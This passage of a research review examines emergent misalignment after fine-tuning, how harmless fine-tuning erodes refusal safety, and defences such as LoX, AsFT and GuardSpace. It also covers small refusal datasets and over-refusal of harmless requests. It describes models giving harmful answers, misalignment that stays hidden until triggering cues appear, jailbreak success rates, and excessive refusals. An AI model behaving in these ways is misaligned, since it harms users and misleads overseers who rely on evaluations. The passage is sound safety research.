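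Misalignment should then be low at very small ranks, where the adapter learns little, peak at intermediate ranks, and be low again at very large ranks, where LoRA resembles full fine-tuning. Cundy trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code at 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each, and found a peak near rank 50.

The evidence is weak, as Cundy acknowledges. Only about 2% of answers were misaligned, and most of the effect came from two questions, one about making a wish and one about making money quickly. Misalignment also persisted at high ranks, where it should vanish if the hypothesis is correct.

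The fall at high ranks may also have other causes. Above rank 192, Cundy had to compress the model's weights to four bits each to fit them in memory. Models that had learned the coding task better answered more questions with code. The judge usually rated those answers incoherent, which removed them from the count.

Results on other data do not fit the predicted curve either. Training a rank-1 adapter on bad medical advice is enough to produce strong misalignment. Soligo and colleagues used both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and every model they tested became misaligned. LoRA may affect how far misalignment spreads, but misalignment can also spread without it.

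The second premise has a deeper problem. The general solution had a lower loss on the training data, so any method that minimises the loss would tend towards it, with or without a preference for small changes. To isolate that preference, researchers would need to compare a narrow and a general solution with the same loss.

The way misalignment is measured adds to the uncertainty. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* argues that many answers the standard test counts as misaligned should not be counted. When misalignment rates are around 2%, a few such answers can change the result.

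### Whether pretraining supplies one general trait

The third premise, which is the largest claim, is that a model already has a single broad trait before fine-tuning, and that many kinds of harmful data can amplify it. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that the result depends much more on the particular training data.

Researchers measured how far 822 varied prompts were from the harmful training prompts in the original model's activation space, using one minus the cosine similarity to the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, they had GPT-5.4 rate how evil each answer was. Answers to closer prompts were rated more evil. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, while in the original models it was −0.07.

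That result resembles the kernel rule from the linearised model, in which a training example affects a new input more when their gradients are similar. But the correlation may overstate how well distance predicts any single answer, because Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 similarly distant prompts and reported the layer with the highest correlation. In three of the four datasets, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer.

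Changing the form of the training data but not its content also had a large effect. Rewriting bad medical advice as computer functions that returned the same advice, and making similar changes to other datasets, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

They also compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, close to what Soligo and colleagues had found. The directions from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04, so they were almost perpendicular.

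Removing a direction gave a similar result. The medical model gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing its own direction lowered this to 1.3%, while removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. This test covered one model, but its result is hard to reconcile with the idea that all harmful training shares a single direction.

An evil personality does not explain the pattern well either. When Li and colleagues instructed the original models to be evil, the answers were more evil on average than after training on insecure code. But unlike after fine-tuning, the relationship with distance was weak and inconsistent, and in one model it was reversed.

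Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, studied where misalignment spreads. They built a grid of prompts from three topics (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarising). They fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one cell and tested them on all twelve.

Misalignment spread more strongly across topics within a task than across tasks within a topic. For example, a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was likely to give harmful finance tutoring too, but less likely to write harmful critiques. Misalignment did spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both tell the user what to do. Earlier studies mostly varied the topic and kept the task as advice, which would make the solution look more general than it is.

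The same researchers ran the kind of pretraining experiment Soligo and colleagues had left out. They pretrained small models on an artificial language in which each task had two valid answers, which they labelled aligned and misaligned. They trained the models to give the aligned answer everywhere, then fine-tuned them to give the misaligned answer in one cell of a grid.

For the easiest task, the misaligned answer spread to other topics at a rate of 15% to 18%, whatever its share of the pretraining data. For the hardest task, the rate rose from about 7% to 15% as that share rose from 32.5% to 100%. Pretraining can therefore affect how widely a behaviour spreads, at least for tasks the model has learned less well. But neither answer was good or bad in itself, so the experiment does not show whether pretraining on human text joins different kinds of harm into one trait.

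A weaker version of the third premise fits most of this evidence. Pretraining seems to supply traits that cover many topics but not all forms of request. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice share directions and attention heads because their training data have a similar form. Insecure code has a different form, and training on it changes the model in a different direction.

A broadly misaligned model can keep some of its earlier behaviour. Rao and colleagues also gave their models openly harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark and saw no strong sign of misalignment. Fine-tuning left the models' responses to these requests largely unchanged, even though it made them give harmful answers to innocent questions.

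### Whether good behaviour spreads too

If harmful behaviour spreads from narrow data, a few hundred refusals might make a model safe much more broadly. The best evidence comes from experiments that repair misaligned models. Askin and colleagues misaligned models on one cell of their grid of topics and tasks, then fine-tuned them on good answers from one cell at a time. Good answers from almost any cell reduced misalignment to near zero, even when both topic and task differed from those of the harmful data.

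Good behaviour therefore spread more evenly than bad behaviour, which had depended strongly on the task. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may explain the difference. If so, the good answers restored behaviour that much larger datasets had already instilled, rather than teaching a broad trait from narrow data. A single refusal could repair a damaged model in the same way.

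They saw a similar imbalance when one model learned from another. Misaligned students of an aligned teacher returned to nearly their original behaviour, while students of a misaligned teacher became only partly misaligned. But the comparison was uneven, because the researchers filtered harmful replies out of some of the misaligned teacher's data and kept everything from the aligned teacher.

All these models had learned good behaviour before the harmful training. If a model hasn't, training it on good examples may not make it safer at all. For example, training a base Llama 2 model on the helpful answers in *LIMA* made it comply with harmful questions more often, so its helpfulness generalized to harmful requests.

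Training on refusals can spread in unwanted ways too. Kaczér and colleagues looked for good examples that would prevent emergent misalignment when mixed into harmful data. They scored each candidate answer by how much harder it was for a misaligned model to predict than for an aligned one:

score = (misaligned model's loss − aligned model's loss) / (aligned model's loss + ε)

Here ε is a small number that keeps the score from becoming huge when the aligned model's loss is close to zero. Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. But training on these refusals made the models give more incoherent answers to general questions. Removing them and keeping other high-scoring answers kept the models more coherent, and the mixture still prevented broad misalignment. This mixture gave the best overall results of the methods tested.

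A repaired model may also keep some of its bad behaviour on prompts that the evaluation doesn't cover. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) reported that common remedies can hide misalignment until a prompt contains cues from the original training. *Alignment fine tuning induces conditional misalignment* follows their design, fine-tuning a broadly misaligned model on harmless data and then testing it on prompts that contain such cues. The standard eight questions contain none, so a model can pass them and still behave harmfully on other prompts.

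## How later training moves the weights and erodes safety

Developers often fine-tune a safe model again, for example on maths problems or customer questions. This often makes the model less safe, even though a simple geometric argument suggests it should hardly affect safety. Researchers disagree about why this happens.

### The reassuring argument

Suppose safe behaviour depends on d directions in a weight space of n dimensions, and later training moves the weights in a random direction. By symmetry, each of the n axes accounts on average for 1/n of the update's squared length, so the d safety directions together account for d/n. With 1,000 safety directions and 8 billion weights, that share is 1.25 parts in 10 million.

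Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove a version of this for an update of length η:

expected safety loss ≈ ½η² × (sum of the curvatures) / n

If only a few of the safety loss's curvatures are large, dividing their sum by billions leaves almost nothing.

Real fine-tuning can do far more damage. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The share of harmful requests that got a harmful reply rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. Extra safety training beforehand, on either 256 or about 10,000 refusals, cut the rate to zero. After the same 100 instructions, it rose to 59.6% in the copy trained on 10,000 refusals and 85.7% in the copy trained on 256, so the smaller dataset gave no lasting protection.

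These runs also damaged the model more generally. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, accuracy fell from the original model's 68.6% to 55.0%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost almost a third of its advantage over guessing. Training on the same 100 instructions with LoRA left accuracy at 68.2% and harmful replies at 2.4%. Harmless data can therefore erode safety badly, but how much depends heavily on the training method.

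The d/n argument is weakest in assuming that later training moves the weights in a random direction. In the linearised model, an update is a weighted sum of training gradients, and ordinary requests share features with harmful ones. For example, the three-weight refusal model had the weights (0.5, 0.5, −1) after training on one harmful English request. Further training on a harmless English request, with a target of 0, lowers the second weight to 0, which reduces the harmful request's score from 1 to 0.5. The update's cosine similarity with the harmful request's gradient is −0.71, whereas a random update in a large model would have a similarity close to zero.

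### How curvature could bend training towards unsafe weights

Springer and colleagues accept that direct overlap of this kind can erode safety, but they focus on tasks whose gradients start perpendicular to the safety directions. They argue that training can still curve into those directions later.

They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix F, which records how strongly small weight changes alter the model's probabilities for safe replies. The eigenvectors with the d largest eigenvalues span what they call the sensitive subspace. Their theory applies under three conditions:

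- Low-rank sensitivity: nearly all the curvature of the safety loss lies in the sensitive subspace.
- Initial orthogonality: the fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component there at the start.
- Curvature coupling: the vector Hg, where H is the Hessian of the fine-tuning loss, has a substantial component there. The number γ measures its size, weighted by the safety curvature.

Hg matters because the gradient changes as the weights move. If training takes very small steps, the weights at time t satisfy

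θ(t) − θ₀ = −t g + ½t² Hg + smaller terms

Inside the sensitive subspace, the −t g term nearly vanishes, so the drift grows as t². The safety loss grows as the square of the drift, so it grows as t⁴.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows the effect. Let the safety loss be 50a², so that only a affects safety, and let the fine-tuning loss be ab − b. Both weights start at 0, where the fine-tuning gradient, (b, a − 1), equals (0, −1), so training first moves only b. Once b is positive, the gradient along a is also positive, and a begins to fall. At t = 0.1, a is about −0.005 and the safety loss is about 0.00125. At t = 0.2, a is about −0.02 and the safety loss is about 0.02, 16 times as high after twice the training time.

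If real models behave this way, safety could look stable early in training and then fail quickly, and a developer who checked only the first gradient would miss the risk.

### What the fourth-power law assumes

The theory assumes that the aligned model's replies exactly match the ideal distribution of safe replies, so the safety loss has zero gradient at the start, leaving only the curvature. A model that answers 6% of harmful requests probably doesn't start with zero gradient. Its safety could improve or worsen in direct proportion to the distance the weights move, and early in training this change would be much larger than a fourth-power effect.

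Springer and colleagues offer a weaker condition, which requires only that the safety loss be at least the quadratic term minus a cubic error. But for this to hold in every direction, the gradient must still be zero, because otherwise a small enough step against the gradient would lower the safety loss and break the condition.

The proof also has a gap, because it shows only that the safety loss is at least a multiple of t⁴ minus an error of order t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so this lower bound can be negative, in which case it guarantees nothing. A fuller expansion does give t⁴ if the initial direction of training has no effect at all on the probabilities of safe replies. The size of the loss then also depends on how those probabilities curve along that direction, and this curvature can add to the coupling or cancel it.

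It is also unclear why the coupling should be strong. If Hg were a random vector, it too would have only d/n of its squared length in the sensitive subspace, so the reassuring argument would also apply to it. The loss of safety follows only where the coupling exists, although Springer and colleagues describe it as inevitable. They did not measure γ because computing it takes too much compute. When they let the sensitive subspace rotate during training, their lower bound on the drift shrinks by another term of order t², so the result holds only if the coupling is strong enough to outweigh the rotation.

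### What their experiments tested

Springer and colleagues estimated Fisher matrices from 100 safe replies, after compressing each weight matrix's gradients to 4,096 numbers. The eigenvalues fell off sharply, as they must if sensitivity is low-rank. Some of this drop was inevitable, since 100 gradients can produce at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score for each finished update:

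overlap score = Δθᵀ F Δθ

The overlap score is high when the update lies along directions to which safety is sensitive. Another model rated the replies to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5. Full fine-tuning on maths problems raised Llama's average rating from 1.11 to 1.38, while bad medical advice raised it to 3.65. The overlap score was also higher for the bad advice. A set of 100 Alpaca instructions was an exception, because it damaged safety without a clearly higher overlap score.

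Under LoRA, the score did not clearly track harm. Llama's rating also stayed at 1.10 after LoRA training on maths or on dialogue summaries, so some harmless fine-tuning did not erode safety on this test.

The overlap score depends only on where training ends, so it cannot show whether the weights entered the sensitive subspace immediately or curved into it. To tell which happened, researchers would have to measure the safety loss repeatedly during training. If the starting model is optimal, the loss should grow with training time t as t² if the weights entered immediately (direct overlap) and as t⁴ if they curved in (curvature coupling).

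### A pull back towards earlier training

Poppi and Lukas (2026), in *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, propose instead that large early phases of training establish a model's dominant behaviour, and that alignment moves the model only a short way from it. Later training on harmless data then tends to carry the model back.

To test this, Poppi and Lukas defined a reversion direction from the model's training history and tracked how the model's activations drifted during later fine-tuning. The drift had a cosine similarity of 0.43 with the reversion direction after a single update and 0.65 by step 20, when about 42% of its squared length lay along that direction. Such early alignment is hard to reconcile with initial orthogonality. But they measured activations, so the result does not directly test a claim about weights.

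All 24 of Poppi and Lukas's measurements exceeded the 99th percentile for random directions. That threshold is fairly easy to exceed, since changes in activations usually concentrate in a few directions. Their intervention provides better evidence, because blocking movement along the reversion direction cut harmful replies from 19.0% to 8.5% with little loss in task performance. Movement along this direction therefore contributed to the loss of safety in their setup, though they do not claim it is the only direction that matters.

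### Changes in the last layers

Guo and colleagues argue that harmless fine-tuning leaves a model's recognition of harm largely intact but disrupts the last layers, which turn that recognition into a refusal. They measured curvature in each part of Llama-3.1-8B, using the largest eigenvalue of a Fisher matrix computed on refusals. Safety training reduced this curvature by a factor of about 100 in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca instructions then raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's down-projection, while curvature in the middle layers kept falling. In a comparison model trained on science questions, the rise in the last layer's down-projection was only 1.2-fold.

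In the theory of Springer and colleagues, sharp curvature makes safety fragile. But Guo and colleagues found that models were still fragile after safety training had made the curvature much flatter. Both could be right that the curvature is low-rank, because a few directions can hold most of it even when the total is small. However, the theory also predicts that a smaller total leads to a smaller loss of safety for a given drift.

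Weaker refusals may have caused the rise in curvature, rather than the reverse. The Fisher matrix in this study uses the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal. For a two-way choice, the square of that gradient is proportional to (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusing. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the square rises 100-fold. This would also explain why safety training had flattened the curvature, but not why the rise occurred only in late layers, so the location of the rise remains informative.

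In another test, the researchers copied activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned one at the position where the reply begins. Copying the final layer's activation restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words. They take this as evidence that the final layer causes the change, but almost any cause would give the same result. The copied activation also contains nearly everything the earlier layers computed, since only a normalisation step and the output matrix come after it.

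There is better evidence that the fine-tuned model still recognises harm. When the researchers passed intermediate activations through the output matrix, the signal for refusal words still rose across its layers, but the signal for compliance rose earlier and ended higher. Starting the reply with a fixed apology cut harmful replies from 85.7% to 34.9% in the model with 256 refusals, and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the model with 10,000. Ten safety examples brought the rate back to zero, much as a single example did in Zhang and colleagues' repair experiments.

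A simpler explanation also fits these results. As with the *LIMA* data, training on helpful answers may directly strengthen compliance with harmful requests too.

### Gentler training and safer data

Guo and colleagues also tested whether developers could avoid the damage by choosing the fine-tuning data. They selected the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training. In the model trained with 256 refusals, this reduced the damage but did not prevent it. Harmful replies reached 54.2%, compared with 83.0% for 100 random examples. In the model trained with 10,000 refusals, a second selection method produced more harmful replies than random selection, at 70.6% compared with 63.4%.

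Changing the training method helped more. The table shows results, in percentages, for the Llama model with 10,000 refusals, which started with no harmful replies and an MMLU accuracy of 63.1%. ASAM trains the model toward weights whose loss stays low when they shift slightly.

| Method | Harmful replies, 100 examples | Harmful replies, 5,000 examples | MMLU, 100 examples | MMLU, 5,000 examples |
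|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 59.6 | 67.6 | 47.2 | 27.6 |
| ASAM | 42.1 | 49.4 | 53.2 | 35.8 |
| LoRA | 11.0 | 31.2 | 65.3 | 63.2 |

The methods that preserved more safety also preserved more general knowledge, so they may work mainly by changing the model less rather than by protecting anything specific to safety. Even with LoRA, harmful replies nearly tripled as the dataset grew.

### Extending the alignment update

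A developer can also strengthen a model before anyone fine-tunes it. Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LoX*, take the alignment update, meaning the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, and exaggerate its strongest part:

W_new = W_base + ΔW_align + α UUᵀΔW_align

The columns of U are the k strongest output patterns of the update. With k = 6 and α = 1.25, the pieces that use those patterns become 2.25 times as strong, and the rest stay the same. The researchers chose k as the smallest number of pieces that could reproduce the aligned model's safety on their own.

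The aim is to raise the refusal score far enough that later training doesn't bring it below the threshold for refusing. Suppose the model refuses when its score is above 0, alignment raised the score from 0 to 1, and later training lowers it by 1.5. The score ends at −0.5 and the model complies. If the developer first raises the score to 2.25, the same training leaves it at 0.75 and the model still refuses.

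Perin and colleagues aligned Llama-2-7B on 65,600 preference examples and then fine-tuned it on three harmless datasets. LoX cut the attack success rate from 11% to 0% after maths training, from 52% to 7% after Dolly and from 32% to 9% after Alpaca. Maths accuracy barely changed, at 36.5% with LoX and 37.1% without it. Longer and stronger training on Dolly reduced LoX's advantage. Among the most helpful models from those runs, attacks succeeded 33% of the time with LoX and 60% without it.

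How well LoX works depends on the quality of the original alignment. With 22,500 alignment examples instead of 65,600, LoX lowered attack success after Alpaca training only from 69% to 56%. On a Mistral model with the larger set, it lowered attack success only from 69% to 66%, and the researchers had to reduce α to 0.5 because stronger extrapolation produced nonsense. Both sets are far larger than a few hundred refusals. Extrapolating the whole update also broke the models sooner than extrapolating only its strongest directions, perhaps because the weaker directions are mostly noise.

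### The narrow safety basin

*AsFT* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same difference between aligned and base weights to restrict later training. The researchers moved the weights of three models along this alignment direction, and separately along a direction from harmful fine-tuning, until safety failed. They could move the weights 13 to 67 times as far along the alignment direction as along the harmful one. They describe the safe region as a narrow basin, long in the alignment direction and steep at the sides.

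Their method adds a penalty for moving sideways:

loss = task loss + λ‖ΔW⊥‖²

Here ΔW⊥ is the part of the new update orthogonal to the alignment direction. LoRA training on harmless news classification did little damage even without the penalty, which lowered the rate of harmful replies from 2.4% to 1.6%. When harmful examples made up a tenth of the data, the penalty cut the rate from 17.6% to 4.0% without reducing accuracy.

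The alignment direction may matter less than this suggests. A weight matrix with 16.8 million entries has only one such direction, so almost any update is nearly orthogonal to it. Harmful updates had an average cosine similarity of only 0.0006 with it. For such an update, the penalty is almost the same as λ‖ΔW‖², an ordinary penalty on distance from the starting weights.

Yang and colleagues also tried penalising only movement along the alignment direction, and the rate of harmful replies stayed high. But if updates hardly move in that direction, this penalty does almost nothing. Comparing AsFT with an equally strong penalty on the whole update would show whether using the alignment direction helps.

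The basin measurements have a similar limit because the steep side was a direction that harmful training had found, not a typical orthogonal direction. Earlier work on safety basins, which Yang and colleagues build on, found that models stay safe under moderate movement in random directions. Most orthogonal movement can therefore be harmless even if some of it is very dangerous.

### Leaving outputs on harmful prompts unchanged

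GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, keeps ΔWX = 0 during LoRA training, where the columns of X are the safe model's activations on a few hundred harmful prompts. The eigenvectors of XXᵀ with eigenvalue zero are input patterns that none of these activations contain. A projector P keeps only those patterns, and the update becomes BAP instead of BA. Since PX = 0,

(W + BAP)X = WX

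Training can adjust B and A freely without changing the matrix's outputs on the recorded activations. GuardSpace also starts the adapter from the parts of W that contribute least on harmful prompts, but removing this step raised harmful replies only from 3.6% to 5.2%.

Both figures come from maths data in which a tenth of the examples were harmful. The model's rate of harmful replies started at 2.4%. After training on harmless maths data alone, it was 8.8% with ordinary LoRA, 2.8% with GuardSpace and 2.4% with AsFT. GuardSpace had the highest maths accuracy, at 26.0%, compared with 24.6% for LoRA and 23.2% for AsFT.

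Springer and colleagues cite GuardSpace as a defence that works only at the start of training, because curvature later steers training around it. If the projector is exact, this cannot happen on the recorded prompts, however large the update. The first layer gives the same outputs as before, so the second layer receives the same inputs, and so on through the model.

The guarantee covers only the prompt tokens, and so only the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Later reply tokens produce activations that may not be in X. An exact projector also requires some input directions that the activations in X don't span. In a model of width 4096, 520 prompts of a dozen tokens each supply over 6,000 activations, enough to span all 4096 dimensions. The developer may then have to treat small eigenvalues as zero, which allows some change in the outputs the guarantee was meant to cover.

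### Two meanings of "orthogonal"

AsFT treats orthogonal movement as dangerous and GuardSpace requires it, but the two are consistent because they measure orthogonality against different things. In AsFT, an update is orthogonal to the alignment update if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. In GuardSpace, each row of the update must be orthogonal to the activations from harmful prompts.

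Suppose the alignment update has rows (0, 0) and (0, 3), and a harmful prompt gives the input (0, 1). The table shows the effects of three later updates.

| Rows of the later update | Orthogonal to alignment update | Output change on harmful prompt | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) and (1, 0) | Yes | (0, 0) | Penalises | Allows |
| (0, 1) and (0, 0) | Yes | (1, 0) | Penalises | Blocks |
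| (0, 0) and (0, −3) | No | (0, −3) | Allows | Blocks |

The update in the top row does not affect the model's response to the harmful prompt, so penalising it does not improve safety on that prompt. The update in the bottom row exactly reverses the alignment update, yet AsFT does not penalise it because it lies along the alignment direction. This could be a serious omission if later training tends to move models back towards their earlier state, as Poppi and Lukas argue. LoX moves the model further from that state, and GuardSpace blocks the reversal wherever it would change outputs on the recorded prompts.

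### Why a small prompt set protects only similar inputs

GuardSpace protects a new prompt only to the extent that its activations resemble those in X. The prompt's input to each matrix splits into a part in the span of the columns of X and a remainder. The update doesn't change the output for the part in the span, but it can change the output for the remainder by any amount.

With the weights (1, 0, 0), the three-weight model scores harmful requests at 1 in both languages and harmless ones at 0. Suppose X contains only a harmful English request, (1, 1, 0), and the developer then trains the model to help more readily with harmless requests in the other language, using a target score of −1. The gradient for those requests lies along (0, 0, 1), which is orthogonal to (1, 1, 0), so the projector leaves it unchanged. Training ends at (1, 0, −1). The harmful English request still scores 1, but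 the score of a harmful request in the other language, which X did not contain, has fallen from 1 to 0.

Adding that request, (1, 0, 1), to X solves the problem. The only updates left are multiples of (1, −1, −1), and training reaches (2, −1, −1). Both harmful requests now score 1, and the harmless request in the other language scores −1, as the developer wanted.

Tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat are consistent with this. With GuardSpace and 120 prompts in X, 24.8% of the model's replies were harmful after training on maths data that included some harmful examples. With more than 220 prompts, the rate fell to between 4% and 6%, and adding more made little difference. The source of the prompts made only a small difference, but every source was a collection of openly harmful or toxic requests. The levelling-off shows that a few hundred prompts can cover requests of that kind, but it doesn't show that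 they cover harmful requests in other forms.

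## How much of the input space a small safety dataset covers

Refusal datasets have the same limit as GuardSpace's prompts, because users can phrase harmful requests in far more ways than a few hundred examples can cover. In the linearised model, one number measures how much a dataset determines the model's output on any new request.

### Coverage of one request

For a refusal score f, that number is

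coverage of x = ‖P∇f(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where P keeps only the part of a gradient that lies in the span of the training gradients. Coverage is this part's share of the squared gradient, from 0 to 1.

In the three-weight model, the harmful request in the other language has the gradient (1, 0, 1), with a squared length of 2. The part of this gradient that lies in the span of the gradients from the two English training requests is (1, 0, 0), with a squared length of 1, so the coverage is one half. The table shows how coverage grows with the training set.

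| Training set | Harmless, English | Harmful, other language | Harmless, other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful English request | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Plus harmless English request | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Plus harmful request in the other language | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When a new input has a coverage of 1, its gradient is a weighted sum of the training gradients. Its score must then change by the same weighted sum of the score changes on the training examples, so every update that fits the data gives it the same score. That score can still be wrong. For example, if the model's feature for harmful content responds to the word "kill", an English request about how to kill weeds has the features (1, 1, 0), the same as the harmful training request. Its coverage is therefore 1, and the model refuses it. Coverage also doesn't depend on the training targets, so training on harmful replies to the same requests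 would cover the same inputs.

At a coverage of 0, gradient descent does not change the score, which is harmless if the model already responded well. At coverages between 0 and 1, the largest change that an update of a given length can make is proportional to the square root of coverage, so a coverage of 0.01 still allows a tenth of the maximum change. The data do not determine how the weights should change along the uncovered part of the gradient.

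With 300 examples and 7 billion weights, a gradient pointing in a random direction would have coverage of about 4 in 100 million. Any useful coverage must come from features that the new request shares with the training requests.

### A hundred similar refusals

Refusals in a safety dataset share many features, so their gradients overlap. Suppose 100 training gradients have length 1, and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.8. The Gram matrix lists their dot products, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 everywhere else. Its largest eigenvalue corresponds to the direction that all the examples share, and equals the sum of any row, 1 + 99 × 0.8 = 80.2. The other 99 eigenvalues correspond to differences between examples, and each is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

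The dataset constrains 100 independent directions, but one is 401 times as strong as each of the others. The participation ratio is

100² / (80.2² + 99 × 0.2²) ≈ 1.6

With 1,000 examples of the same kind it is still 1.6.

Coverage levels off in the same way. The table shows coverage for two new requests. One has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with every training example, as another refusal from the same source might, and the other has a similarity of 0.2 because its form is unfamiliar.

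| Refusals in training | Coverage of similar request | Coverage of unfamiliar request |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 78.0% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 79.8% | 5.0% |
| 1,000 | 80.0% | 5.0% |

A single refusal provides most of the coverage that a thousand would, which fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that one example can repair a damaged model. But adding 999 more raises coverage of the unfamiliar request by only one percentage point. If training on 100 refusals raises the scores on those refusals from 0 to 1, the similar request's score also rises to about 1, while the unfamiliar request's score rises only to 0.25.

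### Harmless requests that look harmful

Suppose a harmless request has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each of the 100 refusals because it uses some of the same words. After the same training, its score is 0.75, closer to refusal than to an answer. Adding another 100 refusals would leave the score at 0.75, roughly double the largest eigenvalue to 160.2, and add more eigenvalues of 0.2.

If we instead add 100 of these harmless lookalikes, with a target of 0, and they also have similarities of 0.8 with one another, the two largest eigenvalues are 140.2 and 20.2, and the rest are 0.2. The eigenvalue of 20.2 belongs to the direction of the difference between the two groups, which the model needs to tell them apart. More refusals cannot strengthen this direction because they all lie on the same side of it.

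The distinction between harmful requests and harmless lookalikes still takes longer to learn than the direction they share. With a learning rate of 0.001, the harmful requests have an average score of 0.58 after 15 steps, and the lookalikes have risen to 0.32. After 100 steps, the scores are 0.94 and 0.06. A short training run can therefore make a model refuse too much, even when the model would learn the distinction from a longer run on the same data.

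The directions with an eigenvalue of 0.2 separate individual examples. Training takes about 11,500 steps to cover 90% of the distance along them, roughly a hundred times as many as for the difference between the groups. Longer training can therefore teach the model an exception that appears only once in the data, but also the accidental wording of a single example.

### Experiments with small safety datasets

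The 2023 experiments by Bianchi and colleagues showed both the benefit and the drawback of training on a few hundred refusals. Most of their tests, including 100 malicious instructions, 100 harmful questions and 178 requests for hateful text, resembled the training data. The experiments did not include adversarial attacks. One less similar test asked models to justify physically dangerous advice, such as lying on the ground when a hungry animal is chasing you. Models trained on more safety data refused more of these requests.

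The safety-trained models also refused harmless requests more often. The researchers compared answers to 50 prompts from XSTest, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" They often preferred the answers of the model trained without safety data, because the safety-trained models tended to refuse. The training mixture was mostly ordinary instructions, but few of these share the wording of harmful requests, so a model can fit the data by treating that wording as a sign of harm.

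The form of a request also mattered. Even the model without safety data gave safe answers when asked whether it agreed with a hateful statement, but it complied when told to write an argument for the same statement. A test with only opinion questions would have made the model look safe.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) later applied a small safety dataset to reasoning models. The researchers gathered 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, leaving 40,961. DeepSeek-R1 wrote a response to each, using a written safety policy for that kind of harm. GPT-4o graded the responses, and 2,368 received full marks. The researchers then removed examples from over-represented sources and harm categories until 1,000 remained.

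Wang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of five models, with 1.5 to 32 billion weights, that had learned reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. StrongREJECT and JBB-Behaviors contain direct harmful requests. WildChat has longer and more varied prompts, and WildJailbreak has adversarial ones, which they regard as further from the training distribution. The table gives the percentage of safe replies, averaged over the five models.

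| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT | 51.2 | 98.5 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 42.2 | 98.2 |
| WildChat | 67.4 | 88.9 |
| WildJailbreak | 55.0 | 90.3 |

The improvement on WildJailbreak is good evidence that 1,000 examples can affect how models respond to requests that differ in form from those examples. But the models still gave unsafe replies to about 10% of the prompts in the two harder tests, compared with under 2% in the direct tests.

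Two of the models were also trained on SafeChain, an earlier set of safety examples with reasoning. Increasing the number of SafeChain examples from 1,000 to 40,000 raised average safety by 5.2 points in the smaller model and 3.5 in the larger. Training on the 1,000 STAR-1 examples gave average safety scores 19.0 and 22.7 points higher than training on the 40,000 SafeChain examples. The advantage was much larger on the direct requests in StrongREJECT, at about 30 points, than on WildChat, where it was 1.6 and 4.1 points.

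This comparison does not show that variety was the reason, because STAR-1 also had stricter filtering and more detailed reasoning. A version made from lower-scoring examples did 11.9 points worse on average. The large gap between 1,000 well-chosen examples and 40,000 others mainly shows that the number of examples is a poor guide to what a model learns from them.

Wang and colleagues also removed the reasoning from the dataset while keeping the requests and final answers. This lowered the 8-billion-weight reasoning model's rate of safe replies from 100% to 98.1% on StrongREJECT and from 92.8% to 82.8% on WildJailbreak. An ordinary Llama model of the same size did better without the reasoning. Its rate rose from 99.7% to 100% on StrongREJECT and from 87.2% to 99.6% on WildJailbreak. A researcher who ran only StrongREJECT, the direct test, would have seen almost no difference between the two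 datasets in either model.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman's rank-1 result also held on BeaverTails, a second test that spans 14 categories of harm, but adding this test broadened the range of topics more than the forms of input.

### The price of fewer false refusals

Fine-tuning on STAR-1 also made models refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. To correct this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the 1,000 harmful requests as harmless ones with a similar structure, and kept 915 after filtering. Adding these to the training data raised the share of XSTest's harmless prompts that two models answered from 68.9% to 78.1%, but average safety fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.

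The lookalikes removed slightly less than a third of the false refusals, but unsafe replies rose by more than half, from 6.0% to 9.7%. One possible reason, based on the linearised model, is that lookalikes lower the score along every feature they share with harmful requests. The model may then answer a harmful request in an unfamiliar form that it had refused because of those features. Pairing lookalikes with harmful requests in that form would teach the model the distinction more directly.

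### Whether varied data do better

Spreading a fixed number of examples across kinds of harm should help if it reduces the overlap between their gradients. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) tested this by adding safety examples to other fine-tuning data. With no safety examples, the model's harmfulness score was 2.37 (lower is better).

| Safety examples | Chosen at random | Spread across harm categories |
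|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
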